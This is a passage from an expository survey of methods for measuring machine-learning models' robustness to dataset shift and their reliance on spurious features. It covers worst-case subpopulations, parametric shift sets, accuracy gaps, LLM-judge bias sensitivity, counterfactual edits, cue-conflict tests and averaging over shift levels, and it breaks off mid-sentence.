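Setting only a minimum size for the worst subpopulation doesn't limit what else can change in it. In the bird example with $\alpha$ = 20%, waterbirds make up 80% of the worst subpopulation but only 23% of the data. If we only wanted to measure the effect of changing backgrounds, this score would also reflect a large change in label frequencies.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, separate the two. The evaluator sorts the variables into those whose distribution must stay fixed ($F$), those that may shift ($S$) and the rest ($R$), and splits the data distribution accordingly:

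$$P = P(F)\; P(S \mid F)\; P(R \mid S, F)$$

Only $P(S \mid F)$ may change. The method looks for the subpopulation of a given share with the highest loss, under the condition that $F$ has the same distribution in it as in the full data. In effect, it takes the worst share $\alpha$ separately within each value of $F$. (Subbaswamy and colleagues write this share as $1-\alpha$.)

If we fix the label in the bird example and let only the background shift, the error rate is 5.9% on the worst 20% of landbirds and 10.7% on the worst 20% of waterbirds. Weighting these rates by the original shares of landbirds (77%) and waterbirds (23%) gives a worst-case accuracy of 93.0%, compared with 91.3% when the label could shift too.

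The medical example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The researchers trained a model on emergency department records from Hospital A, where 2.1% of visits involved sepsis. One input to such a model is whether a doctor has ordered a certain laboratory test. Doctors tend to order the test when they already suspect illness, so the order itself predicts disease, but how well it predicts disease depends on the hospital's testing practices. The researchers therefore held the distribution of demographics and disease status fixed and let test ordering shift.

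They checked the method against a second hospital in the same network, Hospital B, which had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them instead of 11%. In the analysis of Hospital A's data, the ordering rate in the worst subpopulation reached 23% when the share was 39%. The model's accuracy at Hospital B was lower than at Hospital A, and about equal to the estimated worst case for that share. But one hospital isn't enough to establish that the estimate is usually this close. Matching the overall ordering rate also doesn't guarantee that Hospital B lies in the uncertainty set, because the set limits how far ordering can change for each kind of patient.

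Test orders and sepsis were less correlated in the smaller subpopulations, where the model did worse. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively, although doubling the ordering rate barely reduced its performance. They compared it with a second model trained to be stable under changes in test ordering. The smaller the subpopulation's share, the better the second model did relative to the first, and it did significantly better at shares of 10% or less.

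However, a stable model is not necessarily useful. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would have an accuracy of 97.9% at every share, because the method keeps the rate of disease fixed. An evaluator can guard against this by comparing the model with an existing standard. The researchers compared the original model with qSOFA, a simple bedside score, and found that the model was more accurate than qSOFA even on the subpopulations where the model did worst.

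The method also can't evaluate a model in situations that are absent from the data. For example, it can't use emergency department records to estimate how well a model would do in an intensive care unit, where different things happen to patients.

This method's error bars are also disputed. Li, Namkoong and Xia argue that the proof behind them is wrong because it treats the cut-off as a separate unknown without correcting for errors in estimating it. The objection does not affect the definition of the worst case. It may also matter little in practice, because the true cut-off minimises the formula for the tail average, so a small error in the cut-off barely changes the result.

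### Perturbing a named mechanism

Fixing some variables still leaves the others free to change in odd ways. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, have the evaluator specify the form of the change as well. Suppose the probability that a doctor orders a test ($O = 1$) depends on age $A$ and disease $Y$. We can write it as

$$P(O = 1 \mid A, Y) = \sigma(\eta(A, Y))$$

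where $\eta$ is the log-odds of a test and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds into a probability. A shift adds a number $\delta$ to the log-odds and leaves the other mechanisms alone. If doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones, then $\delta = -1$ lowers these rates to 12% and 50%. The evaluator can also use separate numbers for healthy and sick patients, or shift several mechanisms at once. The uncertainty set, which they call a robustness set, contains all shifts within some limit, for example $\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \lambda$, where $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the overall length of the list of numbers.

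Reweighting the existing data gives the loss under any one shift. Under $\delta = -1$, each healthy patient with a test counts 0.44 times and each healthy patient without one 1.2 times. But some shifts produce very large weights, so that a few examples dominate the estimate, and searching for the worst shift this way is a hard optimisation problem. The researchers instead approximate the loss by a second-order expansion around the original distribution:

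$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

The vector $g$ contains the slopes of the loss at $\delta = 0$, and the matrix $H$ contains its curvature. We can estimate both from the original data as covariances. For a uniform change in testing, the slope is the average covariance between the loss and test ordering among patients of the same age and disease status. If tested patients have higher losses than similar untested patients, the slope is positive, and more testing will raise the loss. Efficient algorithms can find the worst shift in the approximation even when many mechanisms shift together.

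The approximation works only for small shifts because it replaces a curve that levels off with a parabola, which keeps rising. If a healthy patient has a 27% probability of being tested, a shift of $\delta = 1$ raises it to 50%, and the second-order approximation gives 51%. A shift of $\delta = 4$ raises it to 95%, but the approximation gives 178%, which is impossible for a probability. Any estimate of the loss based on that figure will also be wrong. For a single mechanism, the researchers prove a bound on the error that grows with the square of the shift, multiplied by how much the relevant covariances change as the shift increases from zero.

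Their main experiment tested a classifier that predicts gender from face photographs. They needed to know the true accuracy after each shift, so they used artificial faces from an image generator trained on CelebA and set the probabilities of attributes such as baldness, lipstick and eyeglasses. Eight attributes could shift, with 31 numbers in $\delta$ and a limit of $\lambda = 2$. Over 100 simulated validation sets, the worst shifts found by the approximation lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. Searching with reweighted data took about 200 times as long and found milder shifts, with an average accuracy of 88.9%.

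One typical shift raised the probability that an older woman is bald from 4.7% to 10.9%, and lowered the probability that a young woman wears lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much. Describing a shift by the probabilities it changes is more useful in practice than giving only a score, because it shows which attributes to investigate.

Thams and colleagues then repeated the search with larger limits. The table shows the true accuracy under the shifts that the approximation found, alongside two estimates of that accuracy.

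| Limit λ | True accuracy | Second-order estimate | Reweighting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% |

Up to $\lambda = 6$, the second-order estimate is within 3 points of the true accuracy, but at $\lambda = 10$ it is 18 points too low. Reweighting stays within about 2 points throughout, so the researchers recommend finding the shift with the approximation and then measuring its effect by reweighting. At the largest limits, however, the approximation also fails to find the worst shift. At $\lambda = 10$, searching by reweighting found shifts with a true accuracy of 59.6%, lower than the 64.8% for the shift the approximation chose as the worst. Reweighting estimated the accuracy under the shifts it found at only 13%.

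### Choosing how wide the set should be

An uncertainty set can be so wide that it includes shifts that would never happen, or so narrow that it leaves out shifts that will. Thams and colleagues raise the first problem with conditional subpopulations of the kind that Subbaswamy and colleagues use. They simulate a model that diagnoses a disease with 75% accuracy from whether patients were tested and what the result was. Doctors test 27% of the healthy patients and 73% of the sick ones. A subpopulation with 20% of each group can therefore consist entirely of healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not. This is the worst case for any share below 27%, even though no hospital tests all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones.

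Their remedy is to show experts the worst shift along with its loss, and to narrow the set if the shift is unrealistic. With no limits on $\delta$, the simulated model's worst-case accuracy is 16%, again because doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Limiting how far testing of the sick can change relative to testing of the healthy raises it to 50%, but in the new worst shift nobody gets tested. If only the overall level of testing can change, and can fall by at most 20 percentage points, the same model's worst-case accuracy is 69%.

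This makes the assumptions visible, but it lets the evaluator keep narrowing the set until the score looks good. Reporting every round, with the reason for each restriction, would reduce that risk.

An evaluator can also justify the choice of a minimum share. Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest setting it to the share of a group the evaluator already wants to protect. For warfarin, they propose the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older, which makes up 5% of the data. The score then also covers other subpopulations of that size that nobody thought to list. Subbaswamy and colleagues plot the test-ordering rate at each share, so a reader can look for the share that corresponds to a believable change. Thams and colleagues regard subpopulations and parametric shifts as complementary. Subpopulations require fewer assumptions about how a mechanism will change, while parametric shifts give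 more control over it.

Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case loss will be too optimistic if the specified shifts miss important real changes. Their experiment allowed the frequencies of attributes to change, but not the appearance of faces with given attributes. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, make a related point about medical and economic studies. Their method, on which Li, Namkoong and Xia built theirs, estimates a treatment's effect on the subpopulation it helps least. They recommend a smaller $\alpha$ when the people studied are unrepresentative, but a reassuring result means little unless the study included diverse people. An alarming result can still be informative. Similarly, one plausible shift that makes a model fail is enough to reveal a weakness, while a good score covers only the shifts in the set.

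All these methods also need the shifting variables to be on record. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, address variables that are not, such as the characteristics of a text's author, or information lost when a language model turns text into numbers. They assume access to unlabelled texts from the new setting. After adjusting the expected loss for the differences that the model can observe, they add a margin for those it can't:

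$$\text{worst-case loss} = \text{adjusted loss} + \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

$C_Y$ measures how much the omitted variables would help to predict the loss, $C_D$ measures how much they would add to the known differences between the two settings, and $\rho$ measures how closely these two contributions are related. The evaluator can calculate the other two terms from the data: $\sigma$, the typical error in predicting the loss from what the model observes, and $\nu$, which grows with the observed differences between the settings. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $\nu$ is 1.2, $C_Y$ and $C_D$ are both 0.3 and $\rho$ is 1, the margin is 0.054. Doubling both $C_Y$ and $C_D$ would quadruple it. The evaluator can't calculate $C_Y$, $C_D$ or $\rho$ without labels from the new setting, so Lin and colleagues choose plausible values by comparison with observed variables. The evaluator no longer has to name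 the variables that might shift, but still has to judge how strong they could be.

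## How is a model's sensitivity to a spurious feature measured?

A bias-sensitivity measure reports how much a model's results change when the spurious feature changes or stops agreeing with the label. Worst-group accuracy and worst-case accuracy instead report how low the model's accuracy can go. Bias sensitivity has no single agreed definition. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, calls worst-group accuracy the most common metric and lists group-balanced accuracy and conflicting-example accuracy as alternatives, but none of these measures a change. Researchers measure the change by comparing different examples with and without the feature, editing the feature within a single example, or making two features conflict in the same example.

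### The accuracy gap

The simplest comparison between different examples is the accuracy gap:

$$\text{Gap} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{aligned}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{conflicting}}$$

If the four groups are weighted equally, the bird classifier from the worked example has an accuracy of 97.5% on aligned examples and 72.5% on conflicting ones, a gap of 25 points. If they are weighted by their share of the training data, the accuracies are 98.3% and 77%, and the gap is 21.3 points. The gap also differs by class: it is 19 points for landbirds (99% on land, 80% on water) and 31 for waterbirds (96% on water, 65% on land). A published gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers pooled the groups.

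A classifier that picks between two classes at random is right half the time on both aligned and conflicting examples, so its gap is zero. It doesn't use the background, but it also can't recognise birds. A training method can also shrink the gap by lowering accuracy on both kinds of example. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80% on aligned examples and from 85% to 75% on conflicting ones, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.

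High accuracy limits the gap too. If the mean of the two accuracies is 90%, the gap can't exceed 20 points, because accuracy on aligned examples can't exceed 100%. A gap therefore needs an accuracy beside it, and accuracy on conflicting examples is a natural choice. (Some researchers instead average results over several shift levels between fully aligned and fully conflicting data.)

### The spurious gap

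The accuracy gap requires someone to have labelled the spurious feature in every test example. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has no such labels. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, get around this by ranking the images in each class by how strongly they show spurious cues:

1. Take a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because people can interpret its internal features more easily. For each class, pick the five features in its second-to-last layer that matter most for that class.
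2. Show people the images that activate each feature most, with heatmaps of the relevant regions, and ask them to mark the feature as core or spurious for the class.
3. Score every image $x$ in class $c$ by its average activation of the class's spurious features $\mathcal{S}(c)$, where $r_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation in the class:

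$$\text{spuriosity}(x, c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}(c)|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

4. Measure the model's accuracy on the $k$ highest-ranked and the $k$ lowest-ranked validation images in the class. The spurious gap is the first accuracy minus the second.

People marked 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs as spurious, across 357 classes. Features have to be marked separately for each class because flowers, for example, are a core feature for daisies but a spurious one for monarch butterflies.

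With $k$ = 10, all 89 models tested did worse on the low-ranked images, with accuracies 10% to 30% lower. The variance of this gap between classes was 3.1 times its variance between models. Models also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Wang and colleagues conclude that reliance on spurious features depends far more on the training data than on the training method, though nearly all of the models had been trained on ImageNet.

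This seems plausible, but the method inflates the variance between classes relative to the variance between models. A class's gap comes from only 20 images, while a model's gap comes from 7,140, so chance adds more variance between classes. Every model also sees the same 20 images per class, so a few unusually hard images would shift all the models' gaps for that class together, even if the difficulty had nothing to do with the spurious cue.

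In 15.7% of the classes, the average gap was negative. Models were 54.2% less accurate on "car wheel" images that showed a lot of the car than on those that didn't. Car bodies are a spurious feature for "car wheel" but a core feature for ImageNet's many car classes, so a model may label these images as a type of car. Some of these answers are arguably not mistakes, because in the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-ranked images contained several objects, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. Negative gaps also cancel positive ones in an average over classes, so two classes with gaps of +30 and −30 points average to zero even if the model relies on a spurious feature in both.

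### Gaps in models that answer questions about images

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, apply the spurious gap to multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. They ask a model whether it sees an object, such as a fire hydrant, and compare its answers on images with and without a cue, such as a road. For images that contain the object, the gap is the difference in how often the model correctly answers "yes". For images without the object, a second gap is the difference in how often it wrongly answers "yes", which they call the hallucination rate. Both rates are necessary because a model that always answered "yes" would have perfect accuracy on images with the object and no gap of either kind, but its hallucination rate would be 100%.

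On photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, Qwen3.5 recognised 96.9% of objects with the cue present and 86.4% without it. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, recognised 88.0% and 67.6%. When the object was absent, the cue raised Qwen3.5's hallucination rate from 0.3% to 6.8% and GPT-4o-mini's from 1.4% to 11.2%.

The choice between a difference and a ratio can reverse a comparison of two models. On ImageNet photographs, the cue raised GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate from 0.2% to 5.2% and LLaVA-v1.6's from 1.0% to 18.4%. LLaVA's increase is larger as a difference (17.4 points against 5), but GPT-4o-mini's is larger as a ratio (26 against 18). GPT-4o-mini's ratio is larger only because its rate without the cue was so close to zero.

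These gaps are also biased upwards, because the researchers keep only the cue with the largest gap for each object. GPT-4 proposes 32 possible cues, a filter removes unsuitable ones, and an object detector ranks the images by each remaining cue. If a model's accuracy were 90% whatever the cue, the gap between two sets of 50 images would have a standard deviation of 6 points by chance, and the largest of 32 independent gaps would average about 12 points. The real inflation should be smaller, because the filter leaves fewer candidates and their rankings overlap. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found evidence of a real signal, but they warn against using the results to compare models directly.

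More fundamentally, any gap measured between different examples may reflect differences other than the feature of interest. X-rays with a pacemaker come from different patients than X-rays without one, and those patients may be harder to diagnose for other reasons. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) found that changing features unrelated to gender in test images shifted the gender bias that benchmarks measured in vision-language models. It recommends reporting how much such features affect the score, because removing all of them from a dataset is unrealistic.

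### Editing text and counting changed answers

If we change only the spurious feature in an example and run the model again, differences between examples can't affect the comparison. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* for language models that judge which of two responses to an instruction is better. Such judges may favour a response because it is long, sounds confident or cites an authority, even when it is wrong.

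The researchers started with pairs of responses that people had compared. For seven of the twelve biases they studied, they had a language model rewrite both responses, adding the cue to the worse one and removing it from the better. For others, they changed the order of the responses, put a statement of gender or race before the better response, or added a claim that most people preferred the worse one. A second language model checked the rewritten pairs and those with identity statements, and the researchers discarded any in which the better response no longer seemed better.

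Their Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR) is the share of originally correct judgments that become wrong after the edit:

$$\mathrm{BSR} = \frac{\text{number of judgments that go from right to wrong}}{\text{number of judgments that were right before the edit}}$$

Excluding judgments that were wrong before the edits is meant to separate bias from lack of ability. Across 18 judges, all from 2025 or earlier, the overall BSR ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a model trained specifically for judging. Length was among the most effective cues, with a BSR of 66.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy before the edits did not predict BSR well. For example, two judges with accuracies of 83.0% and 83.1% had BSRs of 11.4% and 23.3%.

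BSR doesn't count wrong judgments that become right. Zhou and colleagues report these separately, and we can use them to work out each judge's accuracy after the edits:

| Judge | Accuracy before | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 47.6% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 53.4% | 31.6% | 763 | 279 | 42.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | 81.5% |
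| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 81.8% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and JudgeLM-7B have similar BSRs, but the edits lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 21.5 points and JudgeLM-7B's by 10.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell by only about 2 points, because 40% of its wrong judgments became right.

Changes in both directions suggest that something other than the cue is also affecting the answers. A judge that guessed at random would have a BSR of about 50%, because half of its correct guesses would be wrong the second time. It would look extremely biased by that measure but unbiased by its accuracy gap, which would be zero. Purely random changes would go from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. Zhou and colleagues tested for this and could reject the hypothesis of purely random changes for 17 of the 18 judges. The exception was the Skywork judge in the table (p = 0.056).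 That judge scores each response and should give the same text the same score every time, so its changes probably come from the rewording, not from random answers. Two controls would help separate these effects: judging the original pairs twice, and rewording them without adding a cue.

BSR can also miss a reversed bias. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on extra examples in which a worse response often carried the cue. A judge built on Llama-3.1-8B had a BSR of 31.2% when trained without these examples and 9.3% when trained with them. But the judge trained with them was more accurate on the edited pairs (83.7%) than on the original ones (77.2%), so about 60% of its wrong judgments must have become right when the cue was added. One plausible explanation is that it had learned to treat the cue as a sign of a bad response. If so, it was still using the cue and might mark down a good response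 that is long or confident. Edits that add the cue to the better response would test this.

### Removing a cue from an image

With images, researchers usually measure the change in a model's confidence instead of counting changed answers. If $f(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the label and $x'$ is the edited image, the average change is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\right]$$

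An early version, *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), used an image generator to make pairs of faces that differed in one attribute, such as hair colour, and compared a smile detector's scores for the two. *DISCO* (2025) uses the absolute change above for a model that classifies objects as large or small, with the object's position as the spurious feature. It also uses counterfactual accuracy, which measures whether the model's predictions are still right after an edit to the object's size. This second score would detect a model that ignored its input, which would have a sensitivity of zero.

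Pacemakers and chest drains are harder to remove convincingly. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. A separate classifier that recognises the cue guides each step towards an image with or without it, and a mask confines the changes to a small region. To check the method, they trained diagnostic models on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive examples contained the cue. At 50% the cue is uninformative. They then added or removed the cue in a balanced set of test images and measured the average absolute change in confidence:

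| Label | Cue | Trained at 100% | Trained at 75% | Trained at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The scores rise with the strength of the correlation in training, as they should, but they don't fall to zero for the models trained on balanced data, which had no reason to learn the cue. The signed changes help explain why. For the pacemaker model trained at 100%, removing a pacemaker lowered confidence in heart disease by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. For the model trained at 50%, the average signed changes had magnitudes of only 0.01 and 0.02, even though the average absolute change was 0.12. Most of the increases and decreases therefore cancelled out, as we would expect if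 the editing disturbed the images in ways unrelated to heart disease. An absolute score of, say, 0.15 is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a model trained on balanced data for comparison.

Edits can also change more than the cue. In some of the face images, removing a smile altered other parts of the face. A generator can even learn the same correlation as the model being tested, and remove signs of disease along with the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the guiding classifier only on images of diseased patients. An edit that changes only the cue rules out many of the alternative explanations that a comparison between different patients leaves open, though a high score may still not prove that the model relies on the cue.

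*BiasFlow* (2026) edits the model's internal representation instead of the image. If $z$ is the list of numbers by which the network represents an image, and $w$ is a direction of length 1 associated with the spurious feature, the edit removes the part of $z$ that lies along $w$:

$$\tilde z = z - \langle z, w \rangle\, w$$

The score, AblGap, is the absolute difference between the drop in accuracy on examples related to the spurious feature and the drop on unrelated examples. If the edit lowers accuracy by 20 points in one group and 5 in the other, the score is 15. If it lowers accuracy by 30 points in both, the score is 0, even though the model clearly used something along that direction. *BiasFlow* presents the score as a sensitivity test, not as proof that the direction contains only the spurious feature.

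### Setting two cues against each other

Cue-conflict tests put two features in one image that point to different labels. In the best-known version, which Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019, an image has the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. The score is

$$\text{Shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of images that the model classifies by shape and $n_t$ the number it classifies by texture. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet mostly went by texture and people by shape, which led to the widespread view that these networks have a built-in texture bias.

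Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the ratio does not separate a model's preference from its ability. A model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that gets 80% and 20% right. The ratio can also rise when a model gets worse at both. If its accuracy falls from 40% to 30% on shapes and from 40% to 10% on textures, its shape bias rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Similarly, when the researchers stored networks' numbers at lower and lower precision, the networks' ordinary accuracy fell but their shape bias on the original test rose.

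The original test also considers only a few of the model's labels. If a model's top three answers are rabbit, cat and dog, and the test allows only cat and dog, the model counts as having recognised a cat. Under such a restriction, networks trained on ImageNet chose the shape label for 20% of the original images and the texture label for 30%. With all labels allowed, they chose the shape label for 4% and the texture label for 21%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 0.40 with the restriction and 0.16 without it.

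As a replacement, Kim and colleagues made 6,000 images that show either a shape or a texture, but not both. They used ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. For each image, they find the position of the correct label in the model's ranking of all labels, and average the reciprocals:

$$\text{Shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

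Here $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for shape image $i$. Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 give $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58$, whereas accuracy would be 33% because it counts only labels ranked first. Texture sensitivity uses the same formula on the texture images. The researchers still calculate a preference, shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two, but report it with both sensitivities. On this test, the low-precision networks lost sensitivity to both cues.

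Most of the improvement comes from reporting the two sensitivities separately. A ratio of average reciprocal ranks is as ambiguous as a ratio of accuracies, since 0.08 and 0.02 give the same preference as 0.80 and 0.20. Unlike the old test, the new one measures how well a model recognises each cue alone, not which cue it follows when the two disagree. Because the shapes and textures come from different classes, a preference for shape could simply mean that hourglasses are easier to recognise than strawberries.

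In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) had already objected to how the original images were made. The supposed texture cue included colour and parts of the object's outline, and it took up more of the image than the shape did because it covered the background as well as the object. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

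They instead weakened one cue at a time and divided the resulting accuracy by accuracy on the original images. They smoothed out texture with a filter, and broke up local shape by cutting each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed out but only 28% when local shape was broken up, while people kept 98% and 76%, respectively. On this evidence, the network relied mainly on local shape.

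But the two edits were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the filter left about 52% of the texture in the images, while the shuffling left about 18% of the shape. This may explain some of the difference between 80% and 28%. Comparing models under the same edit avoids this problem. After the shuffling, a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy, and an image classifier based on CLIP kept 76%, the same as people. Interpreting these ratios also requires the original accuracy, because a classifier that guesses at random keeps 100% of its accuracy after any edit. In this experiment, all three networks classified at least 93% of the unedited images correctly.

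## What does averaging over shift levels show and hide?

Some bias-sensitivity measures average results over several shift levels (values of ρ, the share of aligned examples), using either a test sweep or a training sweep. In a test sweep, researchers train one model and test it on several datasets, each with a different ρ, so the average describes that model. In a training sweep, they train a new model at each ρ and run the same tests on all of them. This average describes the training method and may not match the behavior of any one of the models.

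### Test sweeps: one model, several test sets

Consider test sets with balanced classes, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label equally often in both classes and the examples within each group stay alike. A random example is aligned with probability ρ and conflicting with probability 1 − ρ, so a fixed model's accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\rho) = \rho\, A_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\rho)\, A_{\text{conflicting}} = A_{\text{conflicting}} + \rho\,(A_{\text{aligned}} - A_{\text{conflicting}})$$

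This is a straight line in ρ whose slope is the accuracy gap. The bird classifier from the worked example gets 97.5% of aligned and 72.5% of conflicting examples right, so its accuracy is 96.25% at ρ = 0.95, 85% at ρ = 0.5 and 73.75% at ρ = 0.05. If the share of waterbirds changed along with ρ, the two pooled accuracies would change too, and the line would no longer be straight.

Because the line is straight, averaging over levels adds nothing. For levels $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_k$ with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and a weighted mean of $\bar\rho$,

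$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{Acc}(\rho_i) = \mathrm{Acc}(\bar\rho)$$

Testing the bird classifier at 5%, 50% and 95% and averaging the results gives 85%, the same as a single test at 50%. With balanced classes, 85% is also the classifier's group-balanced accuracy. Testing at 50%, 75% and 95% raises the average to 90.8%, but only because those levels are higher on average.

Measures of spread don't add any information either. The drop in accuracy from the highest level to the lowest is the gap multiplied by the distance between the levels, so between 95% and 5% the drop is 22.5 points. The standard deviation of the accuracies is the gap multiplied by the standard deviation of the levels. So a published sweep of this type contains only two independent numbers, however many levels it has.

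Accuracy at the worst shift level can also be higher than worst-group accuracy (WGA). The bird classifier does worst at ρ = 0, where its accuracy is 72.5%, the same as its accuracy on conflicting examples, but its WGA is 65%. Running the sweep separately for each class would show the worst group's accuracy, because the endpoints of the two lines are the four group accuracies.

### When a test sweep does add information

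The straight line depends on the score being an average over single examples. AUROC, a common score in medicine, is not. It is the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Each comparison involves two examples, either of which may be aligned or conflicting, so the formula has squared terms:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(\rho) = \rho^2 a + \rho(1-\rho)(b + c) + (1-\rho)^2 d$$

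Here $a$ is the probability of a correct ranking when both examples are aligned, $d$ is the same probability when both are conflicting, and $b$ and $c$ are the probabilities for the two kinds of mixed pair. If $a$ = 1, $b$ = $c$ = 0.9 and $d$ = 0.5, AUROC is 100% at ρ = 1 and 50% at ρ = 0, but 82.5% at ρ = 0.5, rather than the 75% a straight line would give. A third level therefore adds information, but a fourth would not if the examples within each group stayed alike across levels.

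In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, using data in which the patient's sex agreed with the diagnosis 95% of the time. Their baseline network had an AUROC of 98.5% on test data with the same 95% agreement, 80.5% at 50% agreement and 45.8% at 5%. The AUROC at 50% agreement is about 8 points above the midpoint of the other two. At 5%, the network ranked sick patients below healthy ones more often than not.

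A sweep can also reveal that the examples within the groups have changed. In a second task, Müller and colleagues trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with thin or thick strokes as the spurious feature. This time they reported accuracy, which should lie on a straight line. It was 98.2% at ρ = 95%, 86.4% at 50% and 79.3% at 5%. A line through the last two values predicts 93.5% at 95%, almost 5 points below the measured accuracy. This is probably because the researchers held out the 95% set from the training data and also used it to pick the best version of each network, while the other two sets came from separate test data. The 50% and 5% sets imply an accuracy gap of about 16 points between the groups, but the 95% and 5% sets imply 21.

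### Training sweeps: a new model at every level

In a training sweep, accuracy on conflicting examples can change in any way from one level to the next, because each level produces a different model. The test sets need to stay the same across levels. If researchers tested each model on data with the same ρ as its training data, accuracy could rise with ρ even as the models relied more on the spurious feature.

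An older experiment covers the weak end of the range. In *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) made nine two-class problems from ImageNet photographs, such as telling vehicles from green vegetables. They put a small coloured square at the border of every training image. The colour agreed with the class in 52% to 80% of the images, in steps of four points, and they trained ten networks at each level of agreement. They fitted a line to the networks' performance against this level for four kinds of test image. They repeated the tests on subclasses missing from training, such as sunflowers after training on roses.

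| Squares in the test images | Size of slope, familiar subclasses | Size of slope, new subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Same colours, paired with the classes as in training | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| Same colours, paired differently | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| No squares | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| New colours | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Performance rose with the training level when the pairing matched and fell when it didn't, and the effect was already visible between 52% and 60%. When the familiar colours were absent, performance hardly depended on the training level. The networks had therefore learned core features too, but used the squares when the familiar colours were present. Averaging the signed slopes for the matched and mismatched pairings would give a value close to zero and hide this reliance on the squares.

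Bissoto and colleagues expected networks to rely more on the squares when the objects were unfamiliar, but the slopes in that case were slightly flatter. The differences are modest, and the published slopes have no error bars, so this result is weaker than the contrast between familiar and new colours.

### How often a cue appears and how reliable it is

A cue in text may appear in very few examples but predict the label perfectly when it does. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied this by planting actors' names in film reviews. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify reviews as positive or negative. In a few positive training reviews they replaced an actor's name with one chosen name, and in a few negative ones they used a different chosen name. They tested each model on three versions of about 10,000 reviews, which had the original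 name, the chosen name that agreed with the review's label, or the one that conflicted with it.

Their score, Anti-Correlated Accuracy Change (ACAC), is the average drop in accuracy over the two classes when the conflicting name replaces the original:

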